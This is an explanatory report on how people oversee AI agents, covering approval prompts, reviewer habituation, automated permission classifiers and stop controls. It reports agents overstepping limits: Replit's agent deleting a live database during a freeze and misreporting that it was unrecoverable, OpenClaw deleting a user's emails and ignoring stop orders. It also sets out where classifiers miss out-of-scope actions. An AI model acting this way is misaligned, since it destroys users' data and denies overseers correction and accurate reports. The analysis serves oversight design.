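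*Delegation and Oversight* (2026) observes that products which allow more autonomy generally have richer interfaces for supervision. But a richer interface does not guarantee a useful range of control. In the incidents described in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, users had ways to hand over authority but almost none to limit it.

### Where to put a check

A check matters most just before a step that nobody can undo. Designers can sometimes make such steps reversible. If an agent moves files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, a person can check afterwards and lose nothing. But someone has to arrange this in advance, because an undo button works only if the original operation kept whatever is needed to reverse it. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes letting users sort tasks into tiers, for example by how sensitive the data is, how large the consequences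 are and whether they are reversible. The agent could then act alone in some tiers but have to ask in others. If the user were away, it would postpone the decision or refuse the task.

The second criterion is the time budget, which runs from the first moment a person could know of a problem to the last moment when acting would help. If the bookkeeper can see the queue from noon, when the agent adds a transfer, and the bank sends it at six, the budget is six hours. If the transfer first appears on the screen at ten to six, the budget is ten minutes. An instant payment leaves no time to act after the money is sent, so the check has to happen beforehand.

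The person also has to be able to see what is wrong. Suppose a fraudster has replaced a supplier's account number. An approval prompt that shows only the supplier's name and the amount will look normal, and even a careful bookkeeper will approve it. Showing the new account number next to last month's would expose the change. Coding agents often do something similar for file edits by showing the old and new lines together. But according to Wang and colleagues, most approval prompts show little more than the raw command.

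Finally, it matters how often a person is asked to approve an action. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to restructure part of a program can set off dozens of prompts. One remedy is to replace approvals with a sandbox, which limits the model's actions from outside the model. They cite Anthropic's figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox reduced prompts by 84%. However, nobody checks what happens inside the sandbox, so its boundaries have to be right.

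### What a check is worth

A rough calculation helps in comparing places for a check. Let p be the probability that an action is bad, L the loss that cannot be undone if it goes ahead, and q the probability that the person catches it. Each check then prevents an expected loss of about

q × p × L.

Suppose one payment in a thousand is bad and each bad one costs $50,000, so p = 0.001 and L = $50,000. A person who catches half of the bad payments makes each check worth $25. If the person catches one in ten, it is worth $5. (The section on approvals reports what people catch in practice.)

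A check is worthwhile only if its value exceeds its cost. At a wage of $30 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $5, which is worthwhile at q = 0.5 but breaks even at q = 0.1. Delays and wrongly refused payments add to the cost. L is smaller when a payment can be reversed. If the bank can usually recover 90% of the money, L falls to $5,000, and even at q = 0.5 the check is worth $2.50, less than the $5 it costs.

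A check that saves more than it costs according to the formula may still not be worth adding, because q depends on how many other checks the person has to do. Suppose the bookkeeper reviews ten of these large payments a day and catches half of the bad ones, which prevents an expected loss of $250 a day. The firm then adds 190 small payments to the list, with the same p but an L of only $100. If q stays at 0.5, the new checks save another $9.50 a day. If the bookkeeper starts clicking through the longer list and q falls to 0.1, all 200 checks together save only about $52 a day. The longer list leaves the firm worse off if q falls below about 0.48.

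When bad payments are rare, q may fall too. At p = 0.001, the bookkeeper sees a thousand payments on average for every bad one, and after several hundred good ones it is natural to expect the next to be good. A better agent adds to the problem by making bad payments even rarer. If p falls to 0.0001, the check is worth a tenth as much even if the bookkeeper stays just as alert.

A second reviewer does not necessarily help. If two people each catch half of the bad payments independently, together they catch 75%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 20%, together they catch 36%, less than the 50% one attentive person would catch alone. Reviewers also tend to miss the same payments if they see the same incomplete prompt.

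An average value of q can also mislead when someone is trying to get past the check. A fraudster will try to make a payment look ordinary, so q may be high for typing errors and close to zero for the payments with the largest L. In that case, checking account numbers against a verified list may help more than adding another reviewer.

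## Approval before an action

An approval holds a proposed action until a person allows or refuses it, as the bookkeeper's "confirm" button does. Most research on how well people use approvals concerns coding agents, whose users may answer dozens of permission prompts a day.

### From proposed command to execution

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, and the next step is to run the project's tests. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software handles the command as follows in Manual mode, in which the developer approves actions:

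1. The model outputs a tool call containing the command `npm test`, which runs whatever tests the project defines.
2. Claude Code compares the command with the developer's rules. It checks the rules that forbid commands first, then those that require a question, then those that allow commands. The first match decides, so a broad prohibition overrides a narrower permission.
3. If no rule matches, the software checks whether the command is on a built-in list of commands that only read, such as `ls`, which lists files. Those run without a question, but `npm test` is not among them.
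4. The developer sees a prompt with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and up to four options: yes, yes without asking again about `npm test` commands, yes with a switch to automated review, and no.
5. If the developer approves, the software runs the command and sends the output to the model. If the developer refuses and types a reason, the model receives the reason and continues. A refusal without a comment normally stops the agent's turn.

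The second option approves the command on the screen and saves a rule that applies to all later sessions in the same project, so one click can allow a command months later. Approval of a file edit lasts only until the session ends.

Saved rules also compare only the text of a command. If someone changes a project's tests after a developer approves `npm test`, the rule will still allow the command, even though it may now do something different.

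### What an approval should cover

*Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture for people who write software around agents, gives a stricter standard. An approval should cover one exact effect in one exact state, not a goal such as "fix the grades and notify everyone".

To meet this standard, the software prepares the whole action before it asks for approval. The proposal lists the operation, its targets, the values, the timing and the conditions that must hold. The software then computes a digest of the proposal, a short code that changes if anything in the proposal changes. The person's approval applies only to that digest and can be used only once. It also expires, after 15 minutes in the lecture's example. Just before execution, the software computes the digest again and checks that the conditions still hold. If something has changed, it stops and prepares a new proposal.

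The payment agent might propose paying €4,000 to a particular account for invoice 212, on condition that nobody has paid the invoice yet. The bookkeeper approves the proposal at noon. At five past twelve, a colleague pays the same invoice by hand. The approval was right at noon, but carrying it out at ten past would pay the supplier twice. Checking the condition again just before payment prevents this.

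The last part of the standard is a receipt, which records who approved what and which effects followed. The receipt must come from the systems that the action changed, because an agent's account may be wrong. After Replit's agent deleted the live database, it wrongly told the user that the data could not be restored. The user had repeatedly ordered a freeze on changes, but nobody saw the exact database command before it ran.

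### How often people refuse a dangerous command

Even a precisely worded approval request offers no protection if the person clicks "yes" regardless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how often this happens. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated check.

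The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), while the automated check blocked it 937 times (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's block rate stayed about the same throughout.

Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused six that the check allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

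| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the check could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. This is about 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone.

The gain is so small because people rarely caught what the check missed. They refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If the two sets of decisions had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. A reviewer who caught half of the 116 would have raised the total to 94.5%. (Nobody tested how people behave when they know that they are working behind the check.)

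Even a small gain can be worth paying for when the possible loss is large. Suppose that one action in a thousand is bad and that an approval takes ten seconds, which costs about 8 cents at $30 an hour. If a person raises the share of bad actions stopped by 0.57 percentage points, each approval prevents an expected loss of

0.001 × 0.0057 × L,

where L is the loss from one bad action. This exceeds 8 cents only if L is above roughly $15,000. On these figures, a second look makes sense before a command that could wipe out a customer database, but not before one that overwrites a scratch file. The threshold would be higher if the interruption cost more than the ten seconds themselves.

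One reason for caution about the study is that Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the article reporting the result also announces auto mode as the new default and advertises its effect on output. The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment with none of their own files at stake, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer who might lose work. The study also tested only prompts for clearly dangerous commands, where auto mode should do best because it is designed to block destructive ones. The gap of 75 percentage points is probably too large for the test setting alone to explain, but the 13.6% figure is only weak evidence of how often people would catch a wrong account number or a bad plan.

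### Approval in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove that users are careless, because if one command in a thousand were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a raw command, and little is lost by rejecting it because the work has not begun. But a developer may reject a plan just to get a simpler design, so the rejection rate is evidence that people engage with plans and not that they would spot a dangerous step in one.

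Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users do so more often, though they also interrupt the agent more.

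Developers' own accounts are similar. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Still, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests.

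Reviewing code carefully does not seem to make developers much more careful about approving an agent's actions. In a survey of 203 developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*) found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was higher among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who hadn't (43%), even after accounting for how often and how long they had used agents. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were an exception, and less often approved several of the riskiest types of action without close review.

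### Habituation and rare dangers

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Security researchers knew of the problem long before AI agents, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of their work. Few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when installing an app. In a field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people readily accepted consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate. In a large field study of browser warnings, Akhawe and Felt found that the warnings' effectiveness depended strongly on their design.

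The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study fits this pattern. But habituation during the session cannot explain why people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. The testers may have brought the habit from other work, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared what happened in a test environment. These explanations call for different remedies, and a shorter session would help only with fatigue, but the published figures do not distinguish between them.

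People do better when they expect danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over about 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed a third of the threats. Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that went beyond the task, for instance by reading stored passwords. They did worst when the threat was visible only in the log above the prompt.

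The game's author warns that about 34% of the commands were threats, a far higher share than developers meet at work, and that the time pressure was artificial. Players also knew they were looking for threats. The game is therefore a poor guide to how often developers miss dangerous commands in practice, but a better guide to which dangers they find hard to recognise.

Players also blocked safe commands, such as one to clear out old build files, which they blocked 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The others who caught every threat did so partly by blocking more of the safe commands, which would have kept an agent from getting much done.

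### Better prompts

One response is to give the approver more information. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and nothing in the request looks wrong. To spot the problem, the approver has to know what the file contains and what the user asked for.

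They showed 80 volunteers 12 proposals each, half of them unsafe, in one of four interfaces:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The inputs, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
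| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of arranging it more clearly is less certain, because each interface had only 20 users and the statistical range for that comparison includes the possibility of no effect. The clearer arrangement made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe proposals with each of the two fuller interfaces.

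The volunteers made only 12 decisions, and every second proposal was unsafe, so they had little chance to get used to the prompts. The better prompt also took 33 seconds, twice as long as the bare one. At that rate, 300 approvals would take nearly three hours, so detailed prompts are practical only if there are few of them.

### Fewer prompts and standing rules

Letting people decide in advance what an agent may do can reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

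People who were asked to approve every action blocked 60% of the seven excessive ones. In a second group, a model automatically allowed eight of the harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the person. That group blocked 54% of the excessive actions. A third group, which set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, blocked 40%.

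The standing rules had little effect because people avoided deciding in advance, choosing "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked about an action beyond its task, they approved it two times out of three. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people stricter either, although a session of about 11 minutes may be too short for fatigue to matter much.

These participants blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. The prompts described everyday actions in plain language, which probably helped, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. Failing to block an action was not necessarily a mistake, since some of the people who accepted $12 travel insurance may have been glad to have it.

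Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one that people seem more willing to think about. But the approval may be treated as permission for anything that serves the goal. A plan to pay 12 named invoices, for example, could limit this risk by listing the account number and maximum amount for each. The bookkeeper would approve the plan once, and the payment software would check every transfer against it.

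### Automated review

Automated review replaces the human approver with a program. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's version. Actions that only read go ahead without review, as do edits to files inside the project, because the developer can undo them. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so a persuasive but mistaken justification can't influence the decision. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. On 10,000 real tool calls, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.

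That convenience came with a higher miss rate. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the rate rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work does not authorise overwriting its history.

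When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks a person to decide. If nobody is there to ask, the process ends.

This handover gives people a few unusual cases instead of a stream of routine ones. But only actions that the classifier blocks trigger it. If the classifier wrongly allows an action, the action runs at once, and the person may never hear of it. The handover therefore helps when an agent keeps trying forbidden actions, but not when it makes one mistake that looks acceptable.

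Developers can close part of this gap themselves. According to Anthropic, rules that forbid an action or explicitly require asking the user still apply before the classifier in auto mode. A team can therefore let routine commands run under automated review but require human approval for every release to customers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

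### Where automated review fails

The 89% figure applies to clearly dangerous commands. Automated checks have done much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that this outside testing found a miss rate of up to 81%, and that 36.8% of actions never reached the classifier.

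In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests on three products in November. The automated checks approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old test files from a range of tickets, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's files too. The check allowed it because the request didn't limit the deletion to the user's own files.

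Missing information of this kind accounted for most of the failures. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier tool calls. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating whose files, which component and which environment the agent could touch, the miss rate for these actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checks blocked fewer legitimate actions. Switching to a stronger model without adding the sentence did not consistently improve results.

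The sentence helped the agents more than the checks did. When all three repeated the tasks with it, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. However, the rules were complete and correct because the researchers had taken them from the benchmark's answer key, whereas a real user might forget to mention the colleague's files.

Another form of automation predicts such preferences from the user's past decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a model that predicted people's choices about sharing data with 85% accuracy, or 94% when its confidence was high. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, so a model trained on a tired user's decisions could approve requests the user would not want approved.

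### Whether to keep the person

The case for replacing routine approvals is strong. Attention declines with repetition, and many developers already switch the prompts off, so the realistic alternative to automated review is often no review. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon quoted in Hembree (2026), *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, expects people who repeatedly approve agents' actions to do a good job, then an okay one, and soon a poor one. Amazon, like Anthropic, makes money when customers run more agents.

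Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may well have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

A lower miss rate does not guarantee less harm overall, because people give an agent more to do when it needs less attention. In the experiment, people let through 86% of the dangerous commands and the automated check let through 11%. At those rates, the advantage would disappear if agents under automated review attempted about eight times as many dangerous commands as agents under human review. One developer is unlikely to reach that level, but a company that goes from a few supervised agents to hundreds of unsupervised ones could.

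The best argument for keeping human approval is that people know things an automated check cannot look up. The developer knows which files belong to a colleague, and the bookkeeper knows that a supplier is in dispute with the firm. A single classifier also misses the same things for every user, whereas a thousand developers will not all overlook the same thing. People who never review actions may also lose the ability to review them well.

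But the person's knowledge is useful only if the prompt brings it to mind. Asking the bookkeeper to approve 200 transfers a day would waste that knowledge. The payment software could instead let through transfers that match a verified account and an open invoice, and send the bookkeeper only those involving new accounts, disputed invoices or very large sums. Hossain and colleagues similarly suggest sending people the cases in which a monitor lacks evidence and stating what evidence is missing.

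Willison prefers to rely less on approval by people or classifiers and to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. For example, a payment agent that can only prepare transfers cannot send one, even if a tired bookkeeper or a classifier approves it by mistake. Someone still has to send the transfers, though, and that person has to go through the same list of 200.

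## Interrupting and stopping

Once an action has started, a person can no longer refuse it, only interrupt it. Interruption matters more as approvals become rarer, because a developer who has switched off permission prompts usually has no earlier chance to stop a bad command.

### Five kinds of stop

People use the word "stop" for several different operations. For the supplier-payment agent, they compare as follows:

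| Operation | What halts | What may continue | Who can usually trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | New steps in the task, which can resume later | A step already running, background programs | The bookkeeper |
| Cancel | One task, for good | Other tasks, programs the task started | The bookkeeper |
| Emergency stop | Everything the agent is doing | Payments already with the bank | Anyone who can reach the button |
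| Revoking credentials | The agent's access to the bank | The agent itself and its other access, such as email | An administrator or the bank |
| Shutting down the service | Every agent that runs on it | Work already handed to other companies | The company that runs the service |

Users are most likely to be caught out by what keeps running after they stop an agent. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Krebs on Security (2026) notes that it is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a user can cancel a running task by sending "stop", but has to ask the agent to end any background process it has started.

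Stopping a whole session in OpenClaw cancels the waiting tasks before the running one, according to the *Command queue* page of its documentation. If the running task were cancelled first, its end could let the next one start.

Revoking a credential takes effect only when a system checks it. If an administrator withdraws a device's permissions, OpenClaw applies the change to later actions in a task it has already accepted. A bank that has revoked an agent's key will refuse new transfers but may still send those it has already accepted.

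Shutting down the service is the least selective option. It stops the faulty payment agent, but also the agent that was about to run the payroll. The employee who first notices a problem often lacks the authority to shut the service down, and finding someone who has it uses up some of the time available to intervene.

### Emergency stops on machines

Machine builders have worked on the problem of stopping a system for much longer than AI developers have. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop, typically pushing a red button on a yellow background. The stop must always be available and must override all other functions. It stays in force until someone resets it by hand. The reset must not restart the machine; restarting takes a separate command.

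The standard allows two kinds of emergency stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the machine's drives immediately. A category 1 stop keeps them powered until they have brought the machine to a halt, then cuts the power. The choice depends on the machine, since a heavy spinning blade may stop sooner if the motor brakes it than if it coasts. A category 2 stop, which leaves the drives powered after the machine has halted, doesn't qualify as an emergency stop.

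A paused payment agent that still has access to the bank is much like a machine after a category 2 stop, which has stopped moving but still has power. One click on an emergency stop should halt the agent whatever it is doing and cut off its access to the bank until someone restores it.

ISO 13850 also treats the emergency stop as a backup to guards and other protective measures, never a replacement for them. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent of a guard is a limit such as a spending cap set at the bank, which works even if nobody is watching.

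The comparison is limited because cutting power to a press removes the force behind it, whereas an agent's actions take effect largely on other companies' computers, which keep running when the agent stops.

### Stopped but not safe

A stop brings a system to rest, but not necessarily to a safe state, since harm can still follow.

A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is no longer moving, but the traffic behind it is. It would have been safer to keep driving for another half minute and stop on the hard shoulder. (The next section covers automated vehicles that stop themselves.)

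Suppose an agent is moving customer records from one database to another, deleting each old record after copying it. If someone stops it halfway, each database will hold half the customers. A program that reads only the old database will treat the customers already moved as if they had never existed, and this may not cause problems until employees go back to work.

Stopping an agent doesn't recall the messages it has already sent. If an agent has wrongly told 40 of 100 customers that their contracts are ending, stopping it protects the other 60, but the first 40 still believe the message, and some may already be looking for another supplier. Somebody has to find out who received it and write to them, so it helps if the stop leaves the agent's log intact.

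### Abort, finish or undo

The designer of a stop control has to decide whether the software aborts the step in progress immediately, lets it finish, or undoes it.

Aborting ends the harm soonest but may leave the work half done. Letting the step finish avoids this, but the step may be what the person wanted to stop. The size of the step therefore matters. The bookkeeper in the earlier example had to wait for 40 payments because the software treated the whole run as one step. If each payment had been a separate step, at most one more would have gone out.

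The choice between aborting and finishing can be put roughly as a formula. Let h be the harm the step does per second, s the number of seconds it still needs, and D the cost of leaving it half done. Finishing is better when

h × s < D.

Suppose an agent is sending ten wrong invoices a second, each of which will cost €5 to correct, and is 20 seconds from finishing. Letting it finish would cost another €1,000, so aborting is better if it costs €200 to work out which customers got an invoice. If the agent is instead reorganising a database, and continuing does no harm but aborting would leave an hour's repair work, it should finish. The person pressing the button rarely has time for this calculation, so the designer has to do it in advance for each kind of step.

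Designers can avoid much of the dilemma by making an operation atomic, which means that it either takes full effect or has no effect at all. Databases do this with transactions. To move €4,000 between two accounts in the same database, a program proceeds like this:

1. It opens a transaction.
2. It subtracts €4,000 from one account and adds it to the other. The database keeps both changes provisional and records what it needs to reverse them.
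3. It commits the transaction, and both changes become permanent together.

If someone stops the program before the third step, the database discards or reverses the provisional changes, which is called rollback. The first account then has its money back, and no other program has to handle a state where the money has left one account but not reached the other.

When OpenClaw combines several waiting messages into one, it uses a single transaction to add the combined message to the conversation and mark the originals as used. Otherwise, a crash between the two steps could make the agent act on the same messages twice.

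A transaction covers only the database it runs in, so rolling it back does not recall an email or a transfer to another bank. A person can then only take a new action to counteract the first, such as asking for a refund or sending a correction. A supplier may refuse the refund, and customers will have read the first email.

Restoring a backup erases the agent's mistakes, but also any correct records added since the backup was made. If a firm resets its records to their state at noon, it loses every correct order that came in during the afternoon.

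Sometimes nobody knows whether there is anything to undo. Suppose the connection drops after the agent has sent a request to pay a supplier but before the bank confirms it. Resending the request may pay the supplier twice, but giving up may leave the supplier unpaid. Payment services often attach a unique reference to each request so that the bank can recognise and ignore a repeat. When OpenClaw loses the confirmation of a user's answer to a pending question, it reports the uncertainty and does not resend the answer.

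Irreversible steps seem to be a small part of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify nearly a million tool calls by the company's customers, and the model classified 0.8% of them as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Even at that rate, an agent that makes 300 tool calls would take two or three irreversible steps on average. The model classified each call without seeing the full system around it, so it may have been wrong about what the customer could undo.

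### Stops the model has to understand

Software can enforce a stop without involving the model by blocking further tool calls, no longer sending the conversation back to the model, or having the operating system end the program. A stop can also go through the model, which receives the word "stop" as text and responds with a message instead of another tool call.

The second kind has more ways to fail, because the software has to deliver the message while the task is still running, and the model has to interpret it as an order to stop the task and then comply.

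Software may act on a typed "stop" directly or pass it to the model, and the chat window may not show which. OpenClaw's software aborts the task if the whole message matches an entry in its list of stop phrases. By default, other messages sent during a task go to the model, but OpenClaw's *Steering queue* states that they do not interrupt a tool call already running. GitHub's *Steering and queueing messages in the Copilot SDK* describes a similar choice between using a mid-task message to redirect the agent and holding it until the agent has finished.

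The difference became widely known in February 2026 through Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue had used OpenClaw to sort email in a test inbox for weeks, and it had worked well. Yue then moved the agent to a real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing without permission.

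The agent began deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes the screenshots, which show an agent command with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue asked at 6:00 pm what was going on, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The deletions continued. Unable to stop the agent by phone, Yue ran to the Mac mini it was running on. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that killing the relevant processes on that computer ended the episode, a stop that worked through the operating system and did not depend on the model.

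The first of two separate failures was that the agent lost the instruction to wait. According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more text, and the instruction disappeared in the process. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The agent later recorded the instruction in a memory file that survives compaction, which makes it harder to lose. But read-only access to the inbox would have prevented the deletions even without the instruction.

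The second failure was that the orders to stop had no effect, and the reason is less certain. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw already recognised a plain "stop", but none of the three messages consisted of that word alone. If the software did not recognise them as stop commands, it would have handled them as ordinary messages. A copy of the January documentation, in OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), shows that ordinary messages by default waited until the current run had ended. The model would then not have received the orders while it was deleting the email. This explanation is likely but not established, because Yue may have changed the default.

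The next day's version of OpenClaw, 2026.2.24, fits this account. Its release notes, which do not mention Yue, list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among the new stop phrases. OpenClaw also began accepting punctuation after stop phrases. All three of Yue's messages are now on the list.

A longer list helps, but a frightened user may still type something that isn't on it. The software can't react to every message containing "stop", because "don't stop until you've finished" would then halt the task. A button avoids the problem because it has only one meaning. It also has to be on the device the person is holding. Yue had a stop that worked but had to run to another computer to use it.

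### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Even software without a language model can be hard to stop if nobody has decided in advance when to stop it. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and ultimately lost over $460 million. The fullest account of the controls involved is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

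The fault was in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the program's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but had left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted how many shares had already been traded, without testing whether Power Peg would still stop when it should.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician did not install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the same setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold.

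SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with some $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own and would have to buy back.

The SEC found that no control compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The account where the unwanted positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could block orders. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed the limit in about a second. Senior staff saw them growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display account limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

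Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned. The technology team looked for the cause while the orders continued. To try to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left the old code on all eight, so further incoming orders activated Power Peg on those seven too.

Undoing the latest change is a sensible first response to many software faults, but it helps only if the earlier state was safe. In Knight's case, the orders still carried the new setting, and the old code responded to it by starting Power Peg. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have worked without a diagnosis. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

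Knight also missed an earlier chance to intervene. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 automated emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had about an hour and a half to act before the 45 minutes of trading began. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Even if Knight had stopped the orders after one minute, it would have built up nearly $150 million in unwanted positions at the average rate. Stopping would have kept these from growing, but Knight would still have had to unwind them at whatever prices the market offered.

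### How often people interrupt agents

In Anthropic's usage study, about 20% of new users' Claude Code sessions have full automatic approval, compared with over 40% for people who have had 750 sessions. Interruptions also become more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the work Claude Code does between starting and stopping, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

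Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. That is plausible, and it counts against the idea that people who stop approving actions have stopped paying attention. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users and may have worked differently from the start.

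Users mostly interrupt agents for mundane reasons. A model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the user interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally. Some corrections may prevent damage, but the categories do not separate stopping a dangerous deletion from asking for a different file name.

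The interruption rate also doesn't show how many bad actions people miss. Suppose one developer interrupts nine turns in a hundred because the agent is slow, but overlooks a command that deletes a database. Another interrupts only once, just before the same command runs. The first developer has the higher rate, but only the second prevents the deletion. To measure safety, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions the agent attempted, how many of those people stopped in time, and how much damage the rest did.

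Claude Code also stops by itself to ask for clarification, and does so more often than people interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, it asks more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic regards these stops as an important form of oversight, but acknowledges that they may not come at the right moments. They also depend on the model recognizing that it should ask, so they cannot replace a stop enforced by software. Yue's agent, for example, lost its explicit instruction to ask first.

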